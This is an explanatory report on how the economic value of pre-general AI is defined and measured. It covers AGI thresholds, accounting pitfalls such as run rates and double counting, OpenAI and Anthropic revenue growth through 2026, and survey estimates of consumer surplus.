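# How the economic value of AI grows before general AI, and how it is measured

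## What is the economic value of AI, and what counts as general AI?

The economic value of artificial intelligence (AI) is what people and firms gain by using it, including lower production costs, saved time, and services they would otherwise have paid more for or done without. AI has produced some value since the expert systems of the 1980s, which followed hand-written rules to imitate a specialist's judgement. Today's language models, and the agents built on them to carry out multi-step tasks, produce much more. All of these systems are pre-general AI. General AI, which most writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), would be able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people do.

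This report is about how the value of AI grows from year to year before general AI, whether it grows steadily or in bursts, and whether we can learn anything from the pattern so far about how much time is left before general AI. People who argue about these questions often mean different things by "value" and by "general", so we should define both words before looking at any numbers.

### Where the finish line is

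*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of what growth theory implies about advanced AI, uses AGI in nearly the sense above, to mean AI that matches or beats skilled humans at every cognitive task. Nobody can check every cognitive task, so forecasters choose criteria they can check, and these vary from one forecaster to another.

One candidate threshold for general AI is the full automation of remote work. *Consequences of automating remote work*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, defines remote work as work a person can do entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection, and estimates that it makes up about 34% of the tasks in US jobs. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) uses wages to estimate how much an AI industry that automated this work would earn. US workers receive about 60% of GDP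 (gross domestic product, the value of what a country produces), and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The US is roughly a quarter of the world economy, so Erdil multiplied this by four to get $30 trillion, then lowered the figure to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer jobs of this kind. By this estimate, an AI industry that earns $20 trillion a year has automated remote work. This assumes that AI sells for about as much as the labour it replaces. If competing vendors cut their prices far below wages, AI could take over all remote work while earning well under $20 trillion a year.

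*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Requiring every occupation is strict, because falling short in just one would delay the date. The cost limit is loose, because few firms would pay five times as much for a system to do routine work. A footnote in the same post describes the event differently, as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100 and, if so, expected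 it in 2050.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" by economic growth rather than jobs. Her colleague Davidson (2021) reports in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that she meant AI that drives world output to grow by about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current pace. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examine an acceleration of the same size in *Explosive growth from AI automation* and compare it to the Industrial Revolution.

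The world could cross one of these thresholds and still be far from another. Epoch AI modelled an economy in which AI multiplies the supply of remote workers by 100 to 1,000. The result depends on how easily remote work can substitute for other work, such as nursing or construction. If it substitutes poorly, US output only doubles, which over ten years is a little more than 7% growth a year, far below Cotra's threshold. If it substitutes very well, output grows more than tenfold, or over 25% a year, which would meet the threshold if the rest of the world kept up. Epoch AI considers the larger figure more likely, partly because US output fell by only about 9% in the first half of 2020 while roughly a third of workers went remote. This evidence is weak, as Epoch AI partly acknowledges, because the quality of many services changed at the same time.

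In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026), Korinek said that purely cognitive work makes up 10 to 20% of the economy, depending on how it is measured. He said that growth of around 20% a year would require much more automation of physical production, as well as automation of cognitive work.

Some companies have their own definitions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", where "most" is weaker than "essentially all". That wording was too vague for OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its investor, which ended some of Microsoft's rights once AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the test through its revisions. According to a 2024 report by the news site The Information,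 the firms had settled on systems able to generate about $100 billion in total profits for early investors. This was an odd test, since a company could earn that much from ordinary software over enough years. In October 2025 the firms agreed that an expert panel would verify any claim that AGI had been reached. The clause apparently lapsed in April 2026. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* makes the remaining revenue-share payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

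Some people think general AI has already arrived. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may later date AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI's launch materials did not formally claim that the model was AGI. Part of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser distinguishes breadth from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who cares mostly about breadth, declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived.

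For economic questions, the amount of work a system can do matters more. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests the automation of multi-step workflows, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. A system with those scores is very capable, but it does not do essentially all cognitive work, so it is still pre-general AI.

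### Five things people call value

A hypothetical consultancy has one employee, who works 160 hours a month. It sells that work at $50 an hour, or $8,000 a month. It then starts paying $20 a month for an AI assistant that saves the employee two hours a month.

The company that sells the assistant, the vendor, gets $20 a month in *revenue* from this customer. Its *profit* is what remains after costs. Suppose it bought $360 of computers to serve the customer. They last three years, so they cost $10 a month, and electricity costs another $5, which leaves a profit of $5 a month.

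The $360 is *investment spending*, a cost that a firm incurs because it expects value later. The vendor would have spent the same $360 even if the customer had cancelled in the second week. The sums that technology companies put into data centres are also investment, so they don't measure what AI is worth, although commentators often cite them as a sign of it. The value can also exceed the cost. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, an earlier version of their survey, observe that the bill for the Manhattan Project is a poor guide to the importance of the atomic bomb. Investment can also leave a vendor short of cash while it is profitable on paper. In the first month, this one pays out $365 and takes in $20.

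*Consumer surplus* is the most a user would pay for something minus what they actually pay. If the two hours are worth $100 to the consultancy and it pays $20, the surplus is $80. Economists usually use the term only for households. When the buyer is a firm, the gain ends up as higher profit, higher pay for its staff or lower prices for its customers.

The remaining sense is *contribution to GDP*. Statisticians subtract what firms buy from one another to avoid counting the same work twice, so the $20 subscription does not by itself add $20 to GDP. It is a cost to the consultancy and a sale for the vendor, and the two cancel. The vendor's computers do enter GDP, as investment in the month the vendor buys them, provided a domestic firm made them. Any further effect on GDP depends on what the employee does with the two hours.

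If the employee does more client work and the consultancy now sells $8,100 of it a month, GDP rises by $100, which is five times the vendor's revenue.

Alternatively, the employee goes home two hours early on the same pay. Sales stay at $8,000, GDP does not change, and the consultancy is $20 worse off. The employee gains two free hours, worth perhaps $60 to them, but neither GDP nor any company's accounts include that gain.

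Or suppose the consultancy had been paying an agency $100 a month for two hours of bookkeeping, which the employee now does in the time saved. The consultancy stops using the agency and comes out $80 ahead, but the agency loses $100 of sales. Total output is unchanged unless the agency's bookkeeper finds other work.

| Change per month | Employee produces more | Employee works less | Agency loses the job |
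|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's revenue | +$20 | +$20 | +$20 |
| Vendor's profit | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
| Vendor's investment (once) | $360 | $360 | $360 |
| Consultancy's profit | +$80 | −$20 | +$80 |
| Benefit to users minus price | $80 | $40 | $80 |
| GDP, leaving out the computers | +$100 | 0 | 0, or up to about +$100 if the bookkeeper finds other work |
| Labour productivity | +1.25% | +1.27% | +1.25% |

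The vendor's books are identical in all three columns, so nobody could tell from them which of these things had happened. If a household replaced a $100 service with the $20 assistant, GDP at current prices would fall by $80 until the household spent the difference on something else, because household purchases count as final spending.

*Labour productivity*, in the last row, is output per hour worked. It rises in every column because each dollar of output takes fewer hours, but when the employee leaves early, the statistics will show the rise only if someone records the shorter hours. *Total factor productivity* (TFP) is a stricter measure. Its growth is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. When the employee produces more, output rises by 1.25%, but the consultancy also pays $20, or 0.25% of its original output, for the vendor's equipment and power. Subtracting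 these extra inputs leaves TFP growth of about 1%. The two measures can differ widely for AI because it needs so much equipment, and a country can raise its output per hour just by installing many computers.

### Run rates, totals and straight lines

Suppose the vendor has 1,000 customers in January and adds 1,000 every month. In December it has 12,000 customers and earns $240,000. Its *recognised revenue* for the year, the sales that accounting rules assign to those twelve months, is $1.56 million. (If a customer pays $240 in advance for a year, the vendor recognises only $20 a month, as it provides the service.) Its *run rate* is December's revenue times twelve, or $2.88 million. Both numbers are correct, but the run rate is 85% higher than the recognised revenue.

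AI companies and the press often quote run rates. A run rate equals next year's revenue only if sales stay flat, and the faster a company grows, the more its run rate exceeds its revenue over the past year. With steady growth, the year-end run rate is about 1.6 times the revenue of the past twelve months for a company whose sales triple every year, and about 2.6 times for one whose sales grow tenfold.

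Confusing annual value with cumulative value can mislead in a similar way. A product that earns $1 million, $2 million, $4 million and $8 million in successive years has earned $15 million in all, $8 million of it in the last year. Under steady doubling, the latest year accounts for about half of the cumulative total. Much of the value will therefore be recent even if the growth rate never changed, so this concentration is not by itself evidence of a burst of growth.

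To see whether growth has sped up, analysts use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same number (1, 10, 100). If a quantity starts at V₀ and grows at a constant rate g, then after t years it is V = V₀(1 + g)ᵗ. Taking logarithms gives log V = log V₀ + t · log(1 + g), which is a straight line in t whose slope depends only on the growth rate. The line bends upward if the growth rate rises and downward if it falls. The vendor's sales rose by the same amount every month, so their growth rate fell from 100% in February to 9% in December, and their line would flatten on this scale.

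Small differences in growth rates add up over time. In Korinek's example on the podcast, an extra 1.5 percentage points of growth a year for a decade leaves GDP about 16% higher. An economy growing 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and one growing 30% a year doubles in under three.

Davidson compares two histories on logarithmic charts. US output per person has followed a nearly straight line since 1870, growing about 2% a year. World output curves upward over the last two thousand years, as it does in his longer series, where growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Extending the straight line leaves world growth at about 3% in 2100, while extending the curve takes it to 30% within a few decades. Davidson gives some weight to both. He relies more on the straight line for the near future, since it rests on more recent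 and better data, and increasingly on the curve further ahead.

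## How fast has AI revenue grown?

From the end of 2023 to the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled every year. Revenue at Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, grew more than tenfold every year. Both companies sell little besides AI, so their sales are the clearest record of what people pay for it. Earlier AI also made money, but mostly inside companies that sold something else, and we have only scattered estimates for the years before 2022.

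### Before ChatGPT

In 1980 the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) began using an expert system called XCON to check that each customer's order contained the right parts. Estimates of DEC's savings from XCON range from $25 million to $40 million a year. By 1985 companies were spending around $1 billion a year on AI, much of it on in-house departments. Neither figure is comparable to an AI company's sales, because the first measures reduced costs and the second measures spending.

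The boom was over within a few years. Much of the software ran on Lisp machines, specialised computers whose market collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose workstations became fast enough to do the same job. Expert systems were also expensive to keep up to date. XCON had thousands of hand-written rules, and DEC's staff had to revise them whenever the product range changed.

The next wave of AI earned far more, but companies didn't report that revenue separately. From the early 2000s, search engines, advertising systems and online shops increasingly chose what to show each user with machine learning, which finds patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules. Google uses it to predict which ads people will click on. Google's advertising revenue was about $209 billion in 2021, but its accounts don't show how much of that came from better predictions. To find out, Google would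 have to estimate what it would have earned with simpler methods. Two Netflix executives attempted this kind of estimate in 2015, putting the value of the company's recommendations and personalisation at more than $1 billion a year, mostly because fewer subscribers cancelled.

If machine learning accounted for a tenth of Google's advertising revenue in 2021, that would be about $21 billion, more than the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. A revenue series that begins with ChatGPT therefore starts close to zero when the value of AI was already large. It measures how fast a new kind of AI business grew, but exaggerates the growth of AI's total value.

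### The run rates since 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) tracks the company's annualized revenue using executives' statements, press releases and press reports. From March to December 2023, this revenue grew at a pace of 13.8-fold a year, which implies that it started at a little over $200 million. From then until August 2025, it grew 3.2-fold a year.

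The table continues that series and adds Anthropic's. The end-of-2024 figures come from *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025), and Anthropic's next two figures come from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Anthropic's 2026 figures are its own disclosures, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. OpenAI's 2026 figures come from unnamed insiders cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*.

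| Run rate | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $2 billion | about $0.09 billion |
| End of 2024 | $5.5 billion | about $1 billion |
| July–August 2025 | $13 billion | $4 billion |
| End of 2025 | over $20 billion (Epoch AI's projection) | over $9 billion |
| End of September 2026 | about $50 billion | $71 billion |
| Latest | $50 billion (end of November) | $81 billion (end of October) |

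The two latest figures total $131 billion, about 0.7% of the $20 trillion a year that Erdil associates with fully automating remote work.

Anthropic's first figure, a run rate of $87 million at the start of 2024, has the weakest source, a page by the investment firm InterCapital. But it fits the company's later accounts. Steady growth from $87 million to $1 billion over 2024 would have brought in about $370 million during the year, and the accounts imply $386 million. The run rates for early 2025 also fit the revenue Anthropic later reported. Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează* gives $2 billion for the end of March and $3 billion for the end of May. Adding up the run rates month by month gives revenue of about $1.1 billion for the first half of the year, and Anthropic reported $1.16 billion.

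Growth rates are easy to misstate. Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 2.3 times that of the quarter before, and its run rate a little more than tripled, from $9 billion to about $30 billion. According to InterCapital, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the business grew "80-fold" in that quarter alone. That figure only makes sense as an annualised rate, because anything that triples every quarter grows about 80-fold in a year.

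### Anthropic's accounts

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus a US company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. It added third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November. Before these filings, outsiders relied mostly on run rates and leaks.

Anthropic's recognised revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, up 1,089% on the year before, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. That implies revenue of about $386 million in 2024. The two years together total just under $5 billion, less than half of Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026.

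ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $33.242 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.545 billion in the same period a year earlier. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter. The other quarterly figures in the table come from the same reports or were calculated by subtraction.

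| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Added revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | | |
| Q4 2025 | $2.05 billion | 48% | $0.7 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% | $2.7 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | $6.8 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | $5.4 billion |

The growth rates for 2026 match CNBC's calculations, which *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes. CNBC rightly called the fall in quarterly growth from 144% to 47% "a steep drop". Revenue also grew by fewer dollars than in the previous quarter, which doesn't always happen when percentage growth slows. But 47% is almost exactly the growth rate of the last quarter of 2025. Growth was unusually fast in the first half of 2026, then returned to its earlier pace, at which revenue doubles every five to six months.

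Year-on-year growth almost completely hides the third-quarter slowdown. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12.3 times that of a year earlier, compared with 14 times for the first half. A year-on-year multiple is the product of the last four quarterly multiples, here 1.48 × 2.31 × 2.44 × 1.47, and the two quarters in which revenue more than doubled will stay in that product until 2027. Even if revenue did not grow in the fourth quarter, it would still be more than eight times that of the fourth quarter of 2025.

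The burst in growth is even harder to see in annual figures. Anthropic's revenue grew 11.9-fold in 2025. If it earns about $20 billion in the last quarter of 2026, equivalent to three months at October's run rate, its revenue for the year will be about $53 billion, or 11.7 times the 2025 total. Annual growth would then be almost identical in the two years.

Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and its other products is nearing saturation. The October figures count against this. The run rate rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in one month, and three such months would bring growth of 48%, so the slowdown had not continued. Anthropic also bought $5 billion of short-term computing capacity in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's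 *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Such capacity costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts, and a company with too few customers would have little reason to buy it. Competition is another possible cause of the slowdown, since OpenAI cut prices and grew faster in the same quarter.

A better argument that the pace can't last is that existing customers can't keep increasing their spending this fast. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. Total revenue over the past twelve months was about 13 times that of the previous twelve, so if the two figures cover the same period, existing customers account for about 70% of the latest total. A customer that spends $10 million a year now would be spending $810 million after two more years of ninefold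 growth. Few companies could afford that, so more of the growth would soon have to come from new customers. Anthropic has been finding new customers too. The number of customers who spent at least $100,000 over twelve months rose from about 950 to 11,900 in a year.

Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for the nine months is a poor measure of how its business performed. About $94 billion of it was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. As Anthropic's valuation rose, so did the value of notes that investors could convert into its shares, and the company had to record the increase as a loss. The operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, about 3% of revenue, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second.

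### OpenAI's missing $20 billion

OpenAI has not published accounts of this kind, so its numbers are less certain. Its annual revenue first exceeded $1 billion in 2023 and reached $3.7 billion in 2024, and the company expected about $13 billion for 2025. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* first reported that revenue had jumped nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion. Its source was also unnamed, but OpenAI had given the figure to investors. Revenue was nearly three times that of the same quarter of 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*.

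One run rate reported from unnamed sources that autumn was about $20 billion too high. On 29 September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published on the news site Axios, reported that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gave the figure as $50 billion. Sales hadn't fallen between the two reports. Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* traces the mistake to investors who heard that revenue had grown by about 70% and applied that growth to their own August run-rate estimate of about $40 billion.

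The 70% figure may well have been right. A run rate of $50 billion is 70% above $29 billion, which is close to OpenAI's second-quarter revenue when annualized (a little under $7 billion for the quarter, or about $27 billion a year). The $40 billion figure was probably wrong, because investors got it by comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, and the two companies calculate run rates differently.

The $50 billion figure also needs care. Third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, or $40 billion a year, so the run rate at the end of the quarter was 25% above the quarter's average. OpenAI calculates the run rate by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. Sales surged at the end of the quarter after the launch of GPT-6, so the projection could easily have been too high. At the end of November the run rate was still $50 billion, nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook,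 and insiders mostly blamed the lukewarm reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that OpenAI had told investors to expect $70 billion by the end of the year.

OpenAI is missing the target it set in a good quarter, but it is on track to beat its projection from a year earlier, which had revenue growing 2.3-fold in 2026 to about $30 billion. The second and third quarters brought in nearly $17 billion, and a fourth quarter at the November run rate would add $12.5 billion. Those three quarters would total nearly $29.5 billion, so almost any first-quarter revenue would take the year past $30 billion.

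Anthropic's own forecast was much further off, even though the company had the best view of its orders. In October 2025 it expected a run rate of $20 billion to $26 billion in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Aims To Nearly Triple Its Annualized Revenue To $26 Billion*. By the end of October 2026 the run rate was at least three times that.

### Counting the same dollar more than once

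Suppose a law firm pays $100 for an app that reviews contracts. The app's developer pays $60 of that to a model company such as Anthropic, which pays $30 to a cloud provider, which spends $15 on chips. Adding up the four suppliers' sales gives $205 of "AI revenue", although the law firm, the only final customer, spent $100. Counting only the final sale gives the correct total of $100, as does adding up what each supplier keeps after paying the next one ($40 + $30 + $15 + $15).

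The overlap is large for Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, it spent $5.6 billion on computing and had $11.6 billion in revenue, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). In the third quarter, it spent about $10 billion on computing and had $17 billion in revenue. Anthropic bought very little equipment in the first half of the year, so most of its computing spending probably went to cloud companies and other suppliers, which report it as their own AI revenue. Adding Anthropic's third-quarter revenue to what its suppliers earned from it could therefore give a total of as much as $27 billion, when customers paid only $17 billion.

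Timing further complicates the revenue totals, because AI companies' suppliers can plan on future sales before those companies have earned the money to pay for them. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion on computing and infrastructure over periods that stretch to 2045, and OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion by the end of the decade.

Some of the money also circulates within the sector. When Anthropic went public, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought shares worth $26 billion in a private sale, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Several of these companies make chips or rent out computing power. If Anthropic spends a chip maker's investment on that company's chips, the chip maker's sales rise even though no outside customer has paid for AI. This doesn't affect Anthropic's own revenue,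 so it is a reason to distrust sector-wide totals more than the series above.

Revenue figures can also be confusing because companies record sales through partners differently. Say a customer buys $100 of Claude through Amazon's marketplace and Amazon keeps $20. Anthropic could record $100 of revenue and $20 of costs (gross) or just $80 of revenue (net). Its profit is the same either way. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue flows through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If half of all sales went through these marketplaces and they kept 20% (an invented figure), gross accounting would make total revenue 11% higher than net accounting. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue differently, so part of the gap between them may come from accounting. But Anthropic's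 third-quarter revenue was 70% higher than OpenAI's, which is more than an accounting difference of around 11% could explain.

### Who pays, and at what price

Some of Anthropic's customers are AI companies. A start-up that builds a product on Claude may be paying with investors' money, and its spending will stop if investors lose interest. Other developers buy Claude's outputs to train their own models, a practice called distillation. They are paying to build a competitor, so their spending is closer to investment than to ordinary use. Anthropic has tried to limit distillation but has not disclosed how much revenue it brings in. It estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies, which would be around $2 billion for the first nine months. Its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue, so a decision by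 one of them could noticeably change its revenue growth.

All of these revenue figures may depend on prices that are too low to last. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter on $10 billion of revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Its adjusted operating margin was −109%, which means it spent $2.09 for every dollar of sales. Those costs include research and the training of future models, so OpenAI might still make a profit on each answer it sells. If it instead charges less than the cost of serving its customers, some of the present demand would disappear once it raised prices.

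Price cuts, by contrast, can make revenue grow more slowly than use. OpenAI has cut prices aggressively, and in October it launched GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two of its other models. If a company halves its price and customers then use three times as much, revenue rises by only 50%. Revenue can therefore understate the growth in use while overstating lasting demand, and outsiders can't separate the two effects using the published accounts.

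### Comparison with other fast-growing companies

Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* finds four US companies in the past fifty years whose annual revenue grew from less than $1 billion to more than $10 billion within three years: Google, Uber, the gas exporter Cheniere Energy and the vaccine maker Moderna. OpenAI's growth was similar, and only Moderna, whose sales spiked in the pandemic, was clearly faster. The search relied largely on asking AI models for examples and spot-checking their answers, so it may have missed some companies.

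Anthropic has since outpaced OpenAI. Its revenue run rate rose from below $1 billion in 2024 to far above $10 billion in 2026. In the spring of 2025, when the run rate was $3 billion, an investor at the venture firm Meritech said he had looked at more than 200 software companies that had gone public and had never seen such growth. Anthropic's run rate grew from $1 billion to $2 billion in one quarter, compared with six quarters for the data company Snowflake.

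The fastest growth from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue that Epoch AI found was at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which took five years. Tesla and Meta took seven years, Nvidia, Apple and Amazon eight, Walmart nine and Google ten. The median growth rate among these seven American companies was about 30% a year. Anthropic earned less than $10 billion in 2025, and if its revenue in 2027 averages about a quarter more than October's run rate, it will reach $100 billion in two years.

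Epoch AI found only three companies with revenue above $10 billion that had more than doubled it in a single year. Nvidia did so twice in a row. Gilead Sciences grew from $11 billion to $25 billion in 2014 with a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere grew from $16 billion to $33 billion in 2022, when gas prices spiked. Revenue at both companies levelled off and then fell over the next two years. Gilead's drug cured its patients, so they had no reason to buy it again. Anthropic's customers from a year ago, by contrast, are now spending nine times as much.

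## What do revenue and real GDP leave out?

Revenue counts only what customers pay, so it leaves out consumer surplus, the value users get beyond the price. For example, a student who uses the free version of ChatGPT every day adds nothing to OpenAI's subscription revenue, however much they would miss it. Real GDP is meant to measure growth in an economy's output apart from any change in prices, but when one product becomes a hundred times cheaper, the measured growth depends heavily on which year's prices statisticians use to value it.

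### What people would want for giving up AI

Consumer surplus doesn't appear in anyone's accounts, so economists estimate it with surveys. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) explored doing this online at large scale. Researchers offer each participant a single, randomly chosen sum to give up a product for a month, and the answers show what share of users would refuse each amount.

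Collis and Brynjolfsson later applied the method to generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. In a Wall Street Journal article quoted in *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), they estimated that it gave Americans about $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024. They put the combined US revenue of OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google from generative AI that year at roughly $7 billion.

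The slides for a talk by Collis, *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, give the survey results behind the $97 billion:

| Offer for giving up all AI tools for a month | Share of users who refused | Added to the average since the previous offer |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 55.9% | $0.78 |
| $3 | 50.6% | $1.07 |
| $7 | 46.5% | $1.94 |
| $20 | 42.1% | $5.76 |
| $55 | 28.4% | $12.34 |
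| $150 | 27.5% | $26.55 |
| $400 | 12.2% | $49.63 |

The average valuation is the area under the refusal curve, and the last column shows how much of that area falls in each price range. Between $3 and $7, for example, about 49% of users refuse, so that $4 range adds a little under $2. These amounts add up to about $98 a month. Collis multiplied this by 82.3 million users and twelve months to get $97 billion.

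Half of the $98 comes from the range from $150 to $400, but the median user would have given up AI for a month for $3 or $4. The total therefore depends mainly on a minority of users who value AI very highly, and on a few hundred answers to the largest offers.

The date of the estimate is also doubtful. Collis says the survey took place at the end of 2024, but *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports the same $98 average for July 2025, with a median of $3.39. It also mentions a smaller survey from December 2024, with a median of only $0.52. The $97 billion may combine a valuation from mid-2025 with the number of users in 2024, in which case it is probably too high for 2024.

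The newer surveys use offers of up to $500 and a fitted curve instead of straight lines between the points:

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Average value per user per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users | 99 million | 115 million |
| US consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Of the $56 billion increase, about $31 billion came from higher valuations among the original number of users, $19 billion from additional users at the old valuation, and the remaining $5 billion from the increase in valuation applied to those additional users. The latest estimate, from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion for July 2026. The average valuation fell slightly after March, so all of the growth since then came from new users.

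Surplus grew by 58% in the year to July 2026. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled and Anthropic's grew twelvefold. By the third quarter of 2026, their combined revenue was $27 billion a quarter, or $108 billion a year. This isn't directly comparable with the surplus, because it covers the whole world and includes sales to businesses. But the fourteen-to-one ratio of surplus to revenue that Collis and Brynjolfsson reported for 2024 is clearly out of date.

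### How far to trust the surveys

The surveys measure people's *willingness to accept*, the least money they would take to give something up. Consumer surplus is normally based on *willingness to pay*, which is usually lower. Someone with $50 to spare can't pay more than that for an AI assistant, but they could still refuse $200 to give it up. People also tend to ask more for what they already have than they would have paid for it.

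Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that willingness to accept is the right measure here because users already have access to AI. It makes sense for measuring how much worse off people would be without AI, but it is much less useful for estimating what companies could charge. A user who refuses $100 to give up ChatGPT might still stop using it if the free version disappeared and the cheapest subscription cost $30. AI companies therefore could not collect the $183 billion as revenue by raising prices.

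The answers already reflect subscription fees. If AI is worth $60 a month to someone who pays $20 for it, they should accept $40 to give it up, since they also save the fee.

The survey questions about AI were hypothetical, and people may choose differently when they would really lose access. Collis reports that people's valuations of Facebook were 3.5 times as high when researchers made real offers as when the offers were hypothetical. If AI users behave the same way, the surveys greatly understate AI's value. But AI users may behave differently, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave checking their estimates against actual behaviour to future work.

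The cap on offers also makes the estimates too low. The calculation leaves out any value above $500, and 12% of users in March 2026 refused even $500. If these users valued AI at $1,000 a month on average, the overall average would rise by $60, to about $185. But the participants came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. They may be keener on technology than other AI users, which would make the estimates too high.

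Some of the measured surplus is probably in GDP already. Nearly half of the respondents in March 2026 used AI for work. A freelancer who earns an extra $200 a month by using AI would want at least that much to give it up, and GDP already includes that income. Adding the $183 billion to GDP would count this money twice.

The estimates of consumer surplus could therefore be several times too high or too low. Changes between surveys are more reliable, because most of these biases affect every survey. But the fall in average valuations after March is small and could easily be noise.

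### How fast AI gets cheaper

When the price of AI falls, existing users gain even if the vendor's revenue stays the same. Businesses usually pay for AI models by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word on average. Published estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper range from 7% to 900-fold a year, mostly because they measure different things.

Say a company's best model costs $10 per million tokens and answers a question in 1,000 tokens, for 1 cent. A year later the company releases a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. It costs $2 per million tokens but uses 20,000 tokens per answer, so each answer costs 4 cents. A competitor releases a small model that answers as well as the original one, also in 1,000 tokens, at $1 per million tokens, or 0.1 cents an answer. The price per token of the first company's best model has fallen by 80%, but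 the price per answer has quadrupled. The price of an answer as good as last year's has fallen by 90%.

Prices per token have fallen sharply. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) compares GPT-3, which cost $60 per million tokens in June 2020, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost $0.10 in February 2025. This 600-fold drop, or about fourfold a year, understates progress because Gemini 2.0 Flash is also a much better model.

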